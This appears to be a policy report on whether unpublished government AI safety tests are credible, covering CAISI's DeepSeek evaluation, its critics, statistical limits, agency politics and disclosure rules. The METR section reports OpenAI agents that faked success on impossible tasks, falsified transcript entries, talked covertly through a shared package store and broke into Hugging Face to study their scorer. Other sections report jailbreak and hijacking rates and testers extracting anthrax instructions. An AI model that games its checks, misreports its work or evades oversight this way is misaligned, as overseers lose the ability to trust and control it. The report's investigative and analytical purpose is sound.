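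The formula also assumes that each attempt is independent. If the agency gave Heron ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, the 200 attempts would cover only 20 tasks. When a model always fails a particular task, nine more failures at it add almost no information. For a claim about dangerous tasks in general, the limit could be closer to 14 per cent than to 1.5. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement about statistical methods, describes this sort of problem, in which common ways of analysing test results can confuse different kinds of performance or misstate the uncertainty.

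Weak elicitation is a more serious problem, because the confidence limit accounts only for chance and extra attempts don't fix a badly set up test. If the task takes at least 15 steps and the agency's software stops Heron after ten, Heron will fail all 200 attempts. The calculation will correctly show that its success rate *in that software* is below 1.5 per cent, but an attacker who allowed 30 steps might succeed half the time.

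The same caution applies to real results, such as CAISI's (2026) finding that none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. If those attacks had been a random sample, up to 9 per cent of all attacks might still work. But developers can prepare for public attacks, so the sample was not random and the true figure could be higher.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, which it published on 30 September 2025, shows what scientists can do when they have more than a headline. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones that it had built with universities and other agencies. According to NIST, the main findings were:

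- The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.
- One American model cost 35 per cent less on average to perform about as well as DeepSeek's best. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as GPT-5 mini.
- Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as agents running on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
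- With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

CAISI also described its benchmarks, how it counted the computation each model could use, and how it measured censorship. It ran the models from downloaded copies instead of using DeepSeek's own service, according to Ticong (2025) in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. These details were still useful that December, when CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking for censorship and warned readers not to compare the scores with DeepSeek's because it had since added questions.

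Within three weeks, *Latest open artifacts (#15)* (Lambert and Brand, 2025), by two specialists in open models, compared CAISI's scores with those DeepSeek had published. The scores were close on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, but CAISI's were far lower on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair. Lambert and Brand blamed a weak harness, the software through which a model reads files, runs commands and receives the results. They were criticizing CAISI's elicitation in software engineering, one of the two subjects in which CAISI had reported the largest American lead.

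CAISI accepted part of this point in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro the following May. In a footnote, it acknowledged that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, harness and computing budget. For that report, CAISI gave every model the same harness and budget on each benchmark. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published results to rule out a configuration error.

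Testing every model in the same harness may still favour one of them. Brand and Lambert (2026) argued in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that developers train their models to work in particular harnesses, so a simple common one can hide what the models can do. They also traced most of DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall deficit to three benchmarks. One was private, CAISI had scored another differently from the public leaderboards, and CAISI had run only part of the third on DeepSeek and estimated the rest.

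Anyone can check this argument because CAISI published each score separately. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 34 percentage points on the private benchmark, which involves rewriting software in another language, and by at most seven points on the other six. Brand and Lambert cited an index from the research group Epoch AI that shows a lag of three to seven months behind closed models, while CAISI estimated eight months.

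CAISI can reasonably reply that both models scored 96 per cent on one of the six other benchmarks, and a test that easy can't separate them. DeepSeek may also have seen public questions in training, which is why CAISI wanted private ones. Outsiders therefore can't check the benchmarks that best protect against memorised answers. Publishing the scores let readers see that the size of the gap depends on how much weight they give to three tests, but it did not settle the dispute, and Brand and Lambert disagree with each other about how large the gap is.

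The harshest critic was Eric Hartford, who makes AI models without the usual restrictions. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the 2025 report a political attack. Lutnick had given critics some reason for suspicion by announcing that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford's specific complaints vary in quality:

| Complaint | Reply |
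|---|---|
| Nobody can reproduce the private benchmarks | True, but others can rerun the public ones on the downloadable models |
| CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models | Wrong, because gpt-oss is open, though CAISI did not include Meta's or Mistral's models |
| CAISI did not test American models for American bias | Fair, so readers can't tell whether those models favour Washington's views |
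| CAISI gave no method for its cost finding | Overstated, because it compared the cost of similar performance on 13 benchmarks |
| The report blurs running DeepSeek at home with using its Chinese service | Fair as a warning about privacy, but a downloaded model can still obey an attacker |

Hartford also emphasised, correctly, that CAISI had found no hidden surveillance code in the models. None of the main findings contradicted this.

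Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had already found similar weaknesses in the safeguards. In January 2025, they tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1, and all 50 worked, according to Fortune (2025). CAISI's figure of 94 per cent is for a later version of R1 and a different set of requests, so this was not an exact replication. Still, two teams using different prompts reached much the same conclusion, which makes it unlikely that CAISI's result came from a quirk of its own test.

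### METR's investigation inside OpenAI

Scientists who can't download a model depend on what its developer shows them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes what they could and could not see.

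OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which each agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face.

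Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. The agents had worked out how to fake the string that proved success, but they believed an automated scorer would detect this from their transcripts. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI had never switched on the transcript check.

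Other developers can now look for impossible tasks in their own tests and for shared systems that agents might use to communicate. They could not have learned to do this from a headline about "AI agents hacking a company."

To check their evidence, the investigators also picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. They found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries, because agents had learned to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The false entries they found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

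More time changed what the investigators understood. OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. It later invited the investigators back twice and gave them a much broader set. They didn't realise until the third visit that a term they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was the name of one of the agents.

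OpenAI set some of the limits on the investigation. It chose the dates the investigators could cover, which left out agents' use of similar message boards in training since May and the later breach of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix the problem. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

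The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. They also admitted that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their wording and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions.

The investigators' dependence on AI was a further weakness. They could not read over a thousand very long transcripts, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. Its descriptions of the attackers were sometimes too charitable, and it once missed a large amount of data for a chart, which the investigators did not notice for some time. They could not rule out that it had lied to them.

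METR also could not run the main model again. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. UK AISI, by contrast, could replay the test and change one condition at a time when it investigated Mythos 5. METR could describe what the agents wrote before they attacked, but it could not test whether they would have behaved differently with a solvable task. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should trace such behaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months.

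### Can experts with security clearance do the checking instead?

Officials could argue that secret results don't need public checking, because experts with security clearance can review them. Those experts can read the dangerous biology answers and working attacks that no agency should publish. They can also see the model before release, when few people outside the developer can. Ten specialists who carefully review the full record might find more mistakes than a thousand people who read a summary.

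This kind of review catches important errors. When CAISI examined transcripts from 40 public hacking challenges, it found three cases of GPT-5 solving a task by looking up the answer online, and one of o3 doing so. Reviewers with the raw data can also find copying mistakes, wrong answer keys and missing runs.

Reviewers are less likely to catch a mistake that they share with the testers. If everyone in an agency uses the same harness, a reviewer may read every transcript without realising that a better harness would have doubled the score. Lambert and Brand questioned CAISI's software-repair scores because they knew what scores other people had obtained. Replication, in which a separate team runs its own test, is better at exposing such errors.

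| Possible error | Internal review of the records | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or arithmetic mistake | Usually catches it | Shows a discrepancy, but not always the cause |
| Model looked up the answer | Catches it if reviewers read the transcripts | May repeat the error if the answer is still online |
| Wrong answer key | Catches it if reviewers know the subject | Catches it if the team writes its own questions |
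| Weak elicitation | Catches it only if reviewers know a better method | Often catches it, if the team uses different tools |
| Unrepresentative tasks | May raise doubts | Tests whether the result holds on new tasks |
| Lucky or unlucky result | Can calculate the uncertainty | Can reduce it with more attempts |
| Pressure to reach a certain conclusion | Weak if reviewers have the same boss | Stronger if the team has a different employer |

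A second team with security clearance, or another government, could privately replicate a secret test with its own software. For example, UK AISI's separate test of GLM-5.2 showed a weakness on long hacking tasks that a review of CAISI's own records might not have revealed. But if both teams kept their results secret, other scientists could not use them or find a mistake both had made.

An outside team also needs enough access to run a comparable test. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. At the lowest, testers can only send the model questions and read its answers, with little information about how the developer built it. The middle level adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, and the highest lets testers examine them fully and retrain the model. If a team has only the public product, safeguards may hide what the model can do, and usage limits may prevent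 the team from making enough attempts for a statistically meaningful result, such as when it can make only 20 attempts to check a claim based on 200.

The team also needs the same version of the model. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers keep a version available to outside testers after replacing it. Otherwise, if a second team gets a different score, nobody will know whether the first team made a mistake or the model changed.

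## Does an unpublished government test make a safety claim credible?

Most customers will never rerun a government's test or read its records. They hear about the test from a company or an official, usually in a sentence that connects it with the product's safety. Such a sentence can make any of four claims:

- A government tested the model.
- The testers found no serious problem.
- The developer fixed the problems they found.
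- The model is safe to release.

The first claim can be true when the other three are false. A test that finds no problems, or a successful repair, doesn't establish the fourth claim, because the testers may have missed something and because whether a model is "safe" also depends on how much risk people will accept.

### What companies and officials have claimed

ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* reports that when Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would keep working with it to evaluate AI "in order to ensure secure deployment". His words suggest the fourth claim, but a promise of future cooperation supports only the first, and only if the tests take place.

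The American agreements have the same limit. Five leading developers have agreed to share models with CAISI before release, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. Customers can conclude that CAISI is able to test these companies' models, but not that it has tested a particular model or found the results satisfactory. A company might also advertise that its model had gone through the White House's voluntary framework, but customers would not know what that involved unless the framework were published.

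OpenAI came closest to the second claim in April 2026, when it reported that CAISI's biology tests of GPT-5.5 "did not indicate a broad increase" in certain abilities, but those tests cover only one kind of danger. UK AISI can rarely support the second claim. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A customer who learns that UK AISI tested a product should therefore assume that it found safety gaps.

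Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models for UK AISI, gave some support to the third claim. He told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team reports, and that "they actually strengthen their system with us". Davies is well placed to know that developers respond, but only a second test can show that a fix worked. OpenAI changed its system after each round of British tests on GPT-5.6, but the institute still found a way past the safeguards in every round.

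An official implied the fourth claim in June 2026. The Commerce Department ended the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans, according to 张's article for a Chinese financial news site, *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*. Lutnick may have had good evidence, but he published no test that others could examine. UK AISI describes its role more modestly, writing on its website that its close work with companies lets it "support their safety-related decisions", which leaves the decisions to the companies.

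A claim about a published test is much easier to check. In a letter to Lutnick in August, Khanna (2026) quoted the two governments' finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Anyone who thought he was exaggerating could open the assessment and see what the testers had asked the model to do, how often it succeeded and which limits they described.

### Two hundred invented models

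A numerical example shows how much each kind of statement should change a customer's mind. All the figures are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that one new model in five has a serious flaw. A government test flags 75 per cent of the flawed models, but it also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound ones. It gives every other model a clear result. If the government tests 200 models, it gets these results:

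| | Flagged | Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Sound models | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

Before the test, the chance that a given model is flawed is 40 in 200, or 20 per cent. If the government publishes a clear result, customers know the model is one of the 154 in the "clear" column. Ten of those are flawed, so the chance falls to about 6.5 per cent. If the government publishes a flag, the chance rises to 30 in 46, or about 65 per cent.

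Now suppose the government confirms only that it tested the model. It tested all 200, so the confirmation rules none out and the chance stays at 20 per cent. The news could even be a bad sign if governments prefer to test the most capable models, which can do the most harm.

A model's release is also evidence that it passed, because a developer might not release a model that failed. How strong that evidence is depends on what developers do with flagged models. Suppose they hold back half of them, flawed and sound alike. They release the other half, 15 flawed models and eight sound ones, along with the 154 clear ones. Of the 177 models released, 25 are then flawed, or about 14 per cent.

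If developers held back every flagged model, a release would lower the risk from 20 per cent to 6.5 per cent, just as a published clear result would. If they held back none, a release would leave the risk at 20 per cent. When the results are secret and customers don't know how developers respond to them, customers could justify any estimate between these two figures.

### What selective publication would do

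If the government published every clear result and hid every flag, the clear reports would be as reliable as before. Any tested model without a published report would be one of the 46 flagged ones, with a 65 per cent chance of a flaw. Customers could work this out only if they knew the government's rule for publishing results and which models it had tested.

CAISI's silence about American models is different because it covers all of them, so customers can't tell how a particular model did from the lack of a report on it. In the example, the chance of a flaw would stay at 20 per cent. Customers can learn about Kimi K3 from CAISI's published criticism of it, but they can't infer that an American model did better just because they have read nothing bad about that model.

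An agency can also select among its own tests. Suppose it runs two versions, each as accurate as the original and independent of the other, and publishes a clear result if either version gives one. Both versions catch a flawed model only 56 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75), so 44 per cent of flawed models get a published clear result, as do almost all sound ones. The chance of a flaw after a clear result is then about 10 per cent instead of 6.5. With five versions it is 16 per cent, most of the way back to its level before testing. Readers of a clear result therefore need to know how many tests the agency ran, including those it didn't publish.

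### Who runs the American centre?

The public also learns less from a published result if officials can change it. If officials changed half of the flagged results to clear before publication, the public would see 177 clear reports, 25 of them on flawed models. A model with a clear report would then have a 14 per cent chance of a flaw, the same as a model released after a secret test.

Turnover at CAISI has made it harder for outsiders to be confident that its scientists could resist pressure, though nobody has shown that an official changed one of its results. *How AI safety is dying in government* (Axios, February 2025) reported that the Trump administration was targeting CAISI's predecessor institute in its mass firings of probationary employees. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was so new.

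In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as CAISI's director. He was out after four days, according to Transformer. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays the Washington Post's explanation that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. The administration was fighting with the company at the time. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's account, that it picked someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. Both accounts could be true, since the department described when the decision changed and the Post explained why.

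A government can reasonably worry about a director who once worked for a company whose models the centre tests. Britain handled a similar problem differently. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, The New York Times reported. But if the White House objected to Burns because of its quarrel with Anthropic, selling shares would not have helped, and CAISI's staff had reason to think that politics could decide who led them.

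Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent almost four years at the research nonprofit MITRE, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, while the department gave CyberScoop no further details. Khanna wrote in his letter both that Fall had resigned and that the White House had reportedly ousted him. The department has confirmed only the resignation.

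Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as the centre's acting director. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still had none on 8 November, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

A temporary leader is weak evidence of interference. UK AISI also had one, Adam Beaumont from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and it published critical findings about named models while he led it. The circumstances of Burns's departure are more worrying than the vacancy.

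### Budgets and staff

Published comparisons of the two bodies' budgets seem to disagree:

| Source | US centre | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| ABC News | $10 million a year | About eight times as much |
| Transformer | About $15 million this year | Almost six times as much |
| The New York Times | About $10 million this year | £360 million in government backing |
| UK AISI | Not given | £66 million a year |

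The figures for the centre's annual budget differ mostly over whether to count a loan. According to the think tank IFP, Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, and a government technology fund lent it another $10 million over two years. Adding half the loan gives $15 million. At the exchange rate The New York Times used, UK AISI's £66 million is about $88 million, almost six times the larger American figure and almost nine times the smaller one. The £360 million must cover several years, so comparing it with an annual American budget greatly exaggerates the gap.

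Staff numbers are less certain. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees at UK AISI, while UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. Transformer reported that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff as its US counterpart, CAISI, which would give CAISI about 30 people. CAISI describes its teams as small on its website but gives no total.

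Both bodies get their money from the governments they advise, so funding does not make them independent. But a small team can run fewer tests, has less time to check a developer's fixes and needs more help from the developer. IFP estimated that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do everything in the administration's AI plan. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, before Claude Mythos Preview came out.

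OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. If the centre came to rely on companies to lobby for its budget, it would have another reason not to offend them, though OpenAI's request doesn't show that the centre treats OpenAI leniently.

### Closer to the White House

Reuters, citing The Information, wrote that the October plan would move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The request for informal reports to a White House office, which became public in November, would also strengthen the centre's ties to the White House.

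Critics see political pressure and worry that it would favour the technology industry, the Associated Press reported. The best evidence for their view is Cairncross's reported role in the June halt to CAISI's public reports. Testers who report to him may hesitate to propose a publication he would dislike. The informality adds to the problem, because outsiders don't know whether any rule sets who may change a draft.

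Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. A White House official explained the October plan by saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

The events of June support this. CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's model, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what it could do, but Transformer concluded that CAISI's tests had little effect on the decision to suspend the model. Amazon's warning went instead to Treasury Secretary Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, as Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) pointed out. Testers with better access to the president's advisers might have talked them out of an overreaction, or given them firmer evidence for acting.

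Britain's experience suggests that a tester can be close to political leaders and still publish. In May UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, yet the institute has continued to report weaknesses in named products. The American centre moved closer to the White House after White House officials had reportedly stopped its reports. It could gain influence within the government but find it harder to convince outsiders. Publishing even one report that criticised a current American model would reassure them more than any statement about the centre's independence.

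Moving the tests out of government would not necessarily solve this problem. 张 reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an industry-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body. Such a body would be more distant from the White House, but it would have closer ties to the companies. Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as prime minister, told The New York Times that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework".

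### How similar are car-crash tests?

The Associated Press contrasted AI testing with that of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. Buyers can compare named car models on the same test, run by an agency that doesn't sell cars.

The comparison with car crash ratings works best for dangers to the customer. Car buyers could be hurt in a crash, so they have a reason to prefer a car with a good rating. Similarly, a business that uses an AI agent suffers if a malicious email tricks the agent into sending out the business's files. Published ratings for resistance to such attacks would help businesses choose an agent and would reward careful developers.

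Public ratings work less well for hacking and biological weapons. The victims of a cyberattack did not choose the attacker's model, so they can't protect themselves by buying a better one. Attackers could also use the ratings to find the model with the worst safeguards.

Testing AI models also differs from crash-testing cars in practical ways. A tester can buy a car without the manufacturer's permission, but needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. Attackers learn from earlier attempts and keep trying new methods, and a developer can change a model's filters after the test, so a rating may soon be out of date.

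American carmakers have to meet compulsory safety standards, so even a large fall in road deaths would not prove that publishing crash ratings works. AI developers face no such national standards for the dangers these tests cover. In September, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News. Without a minimum standard to back them up, published AI ratings might achieve less than crash ratings, but they would also be one of the few sources of pressure on a careless developer.

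### Private tests can still make models safer

A defender of secrecy can reply that a test can be useful without being public. In May, The New York Times watched four UK AISI experts try to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. The chatbot refused at first, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot. UK AISI shares such findings with developers, and a developer that fixes the weakness makes its product safer even if customers never hear about it.

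Suppose, in the invented example, that developers release all 200 models but first repair half of the 30 flawed ones that the test flags. Secret testing would then cut the number of flawed models on sale from 40 to 25, which is 12.5 per cent of the 200. This benefit is a strong argument for continuing the tests, whatever governments decide about publication.

An unpublished test does not make an individual developer's safety claim credible. If the results were public, a hospital could choose a model with a clear result, which would have a 6.5 per cent chance of a flaw. It could avoid the 46 flagged models, of which 15, or about 33 per cent, would be flawed. If the results were secret, the hospital could not tell the two groups apart.

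This confusion would benefit developers that ignored the testers' warnings. Neither government's testers can force a company to fix anything, and a company that left a flaw in place could advertise its government test as truthfully as one that spent months fixing it.

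## What rules could release more without releasing hazardous detail?

A hospital could compare two AI models using a page of test results that contained no attack prompts, laboratory steps or unfixed flaws. British and American officials can currently choose whether to publish such a page. A rule could limit that discretion, but it would have to specify who decides what to leave out.

| Arrangement | Who decides what stays secret | What the public gets | Secrecy concern it meets | How someone could abuse it |
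|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified summary with a classified annex | The agency | Main findings | Hazardous detail, secret methods | Officials move awkward findings into the annex |
| Publication by default, with stated grounds for redaction | Whoever publishes, unless a reviewer can overrule them | The report, with marked gaps | Any concern on the list of grounds | Officials or companies stretch a vague ground |
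| Release once a flaw is fixed | Whoever confirms the fix | The full finding, but late | Unfixed weaknesses | A developer puts off the fix |
| Anonymous or combined results | The tester | Trends | Commercial harm, guiding attackers to a product | The worst product disappears into an average |
| Review by cleared experts | The agency that grants clearance | The experts' verdict | Almost all | The agency picks friendly reviewers |
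| Confidential reports to legislators | The agency, unless a law sets the contents | Often nothing directly | Almost all | Officials claim to have told Congress or Parliament, whose members can't discuss it |

### A public summary with a secret annex

Congress has considered this arrangement for a related problem. The proposed Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have the NSA write classified and public versions of a guide to protecting American AI developers from foreign hackers, MeriTalk reported. The agency would also report to Congress within 90 days and again within 270, with public versions of the reports, according to Congress.wiki. The sponsors evidently thought that even an intelligence agency could write for the public. Unlike a security guide, though, a test report may embarrass a company.

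Britain has published criticism of a named company's products after secret testing. Staff with security clearance examined Huawei's telecommunications equipment at a centre that Huawei paid for. In 2019 the centre's oversight board, led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, reported serious defects in how Huawei wrote its software. The board described the defects in general terms, and details of the specific flaws went to Huawei and the phone companies.

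A summary can also contain almost no information. OpenAI's account of CAISI's biology tests on GPT-5.5 had no scores and did not describe the scenarios. An agency could write its own summary the same way and put everything informative in the annex. A rule could prevent this by listing in advance what every summary must include, such as the model version tested, the number of tasks and attempts, the scores, and whether the safeguards were on.

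### Publication unless there is a reason against it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish certain documents and lets them redact these only for listed reasons. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

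A developer may redact these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. The explanation helps readers understand what kind of secret a redaction is meant to protect.

However, the developer makes the first decision about what to redact from its own documents. It could call an unflattering result a trade secret, and readers would have no way to check. A similar rule for government testers would work better if someone outside the agency could read the original and overrule a redaction.

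SB 53's requirement to disclose the involvement of outside evaluators may occasionally reveal something about a government's tests, since a government institute can be an outside evaluator. But a developer might satisfy the requirement with a sentence confirming that outsiders took part. Anthropic's reference in September to an unnamed external "partner" suggests how brief that sentence could be.

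The European Union relies more on confidential reporting. Developers can follow its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model that could pose a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm to health, security or society. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce such risks, and they may leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office therefore sees much more than the public does, and developers have considerable room to argue that no summary is needed.

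Signatories must also give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models. Charnock and colleagues point out that this can mean anything from current best practice to more innovative methods, and that the code doesn't specify what access evaluators should get in each case.

SB 53 and the code apply to developers, so neither requires a government to publish the results of its own tests. As a state, California can't order a federal agency to publish its work.

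### Waiting for a fix

Delayed release works well for an ordinary software flaw, but badly if the flaw is never fixed. By early November 2026, Anthropic knew of fixes for only about 12 per cent of the flaws it had reported to software makers, so a rule requiring a fix before disclosure would have kept the rest secret.

A rule that delays disclosure until a weakness is fixed is even harder to apply to a model's safeguards. UK AISI found new ways past GPT-5.6's safeguards after each round of repairs, so there was no clear date on which OpenAI had fixed the problem. A developer might also have less reason to hurry if the findings stayed private until the repair was finished.

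A fixed deadline would deal with the delay, but it could force an agency to publish instructions for attacking equipment that nobody can repair. The rule could instead require the agency to publish the finding on the day of release and set a deadline only for the method. If there were still no fix by then, the agency would publish its reason for continuing to withhold the method.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved H.R. 9333, which would have NIST set up a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI systems and a national database to track them. If the public could see when each report arrived and when the developer responded, stalling would be easier to spot, even without the technical details.

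### Removing the names

UK AISI already combines results from many models to show trends. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an annual report that combines and anonymises the serious safety incidents developers have reported to it, but this requirement does not cover tests.

Results are hard to keep anonymous when only a few companies make frontier models. If an agency publishes an average score of 60 per cent for three unnamed models, and two of the developers publish their own scores of 50 and 55 per cent in their system cards, anyone can work out that the third model scored 75 per cent (3 × 60 − 50 − 55). To prevent this, the agency has to combine more models or publish less precise figures, and both make the results less useful.

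Combined results also can't help a customer choose a product, and they conceal which developer did worst. A time limit on withholding names would reduce both problems. For example, a rule could require the agency to add the names after two years, or once the developers had withdrawn the models. Under a two-year limit, the public would have learned in May 2026 which products UK AISI had called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

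### Telling a few people in confidence

Independent experts with security clearance could read the parts of a report that should not be published. Charnock and colleagues describe how other industries already let outsiders inspect secret material under tight controls. Reviewers may have to read documents in a supervised room and use accounts that expire automatically, and they may get access only to what their task requires.

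The agency usually decides who gets clearance, so it could exclude its critics. The public also learns little from a statement that "experts reviewed the results", since the experts could have found no problems or could have objected and been ignored. Reviewers would be more useful if they chose their own questions and could publish a short unclassified verdict, including any disagreement, and if officials could cut material from it only for security reasons.

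Confidential reports to legislators have a different advantage, which is that their readers control the agency's budget and can change the law. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament hears secret evidence and publishes reports with asterisks in place of removed passages. The prime minister can remove material that would harm the security agencies' work, but must consult the committee first, and the report must show that material was removed. A committee that saw UK AISI's unpublished results could work the same way.

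Without a public version, confidential reporting can weaken accountability. Ministers can tell critics that Parliament has the information, while the few members who have read it cannot publicly explain why they are worried. Reporting to people with different political loyalties reduces this risk. Under the draft Great American AI Act, state attorneys general could ask for the non-public information that developers and their auditors send to the federal government. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, explains that this is "so the federal government isn't a single point of failure".

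### What Congress has proposed

None of the main American proposals is known to include a clear duty on the government to publish its own test results.

| Proposal | Government testing | Publishing the government's results | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Voluntary, by a centre in NIST | The director may publish | House committee approved it in June 2026 |
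| Great American AI Act | By the same centre, alongside licensed private auditors | No duty in the official summary | Draft, with one part since introduced as a bill |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Compulsory and classified, by the Energy Department | No duty | Introduced in September 2025 |
| American AI Security Act | Compulsory, by the NSA | No duty reported | Introduced in September 2026 |
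| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | Continuous, by government and outside testers | Not settled | Principles only |

H.R. 9363 would do the most to secure CAISI's future, because the centre has no law of its own. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered the revised text, and the committee sent the bill to the full House on 25 June by 29 votes to none. The American Institute of Physics' bill page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no later action.

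The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) has a one-sentence publication clause, under which the centre's director "may" publish an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". CAISI can already do that, but as of early December it had published nothing devoted to an American model. None of the amendments the committee listed concerned publication.

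The confidentiality clause is much stronger. It would exempt information that a developer gives the centre from freedom-of-information requests, and the centre could release that information only with the developer's consent. No level of government could use the information to regulate that developer. It is unclear whether the clause covers scores from the centre's own tests of a model that the developer lent it. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence that excludes the centre's own findings from the clause.

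Transformer argued that establishing the centre in law would help protect it from political influence. H.R. 9363 would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre, but no harder to silence it. The commerce secretary would still appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no special protection from dismissal. Publications would go through NIST's internal review only as far as the director found practicable. The White House could repeat its reported instruction of June 2026, and a director who obeyed would not violate the bill.

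The bill would still improve on current practice in one respect, by requiring the centre to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, including their characteristics and capabilities. Under Trump's executive order, the threshold for a covered frontier model is classified. The commerce secretary would also send two congressional committees an annual report on the centre's budget and priorities and on new AI capabilities, but the report would not have to include a list of the models the centre tested or what it found.

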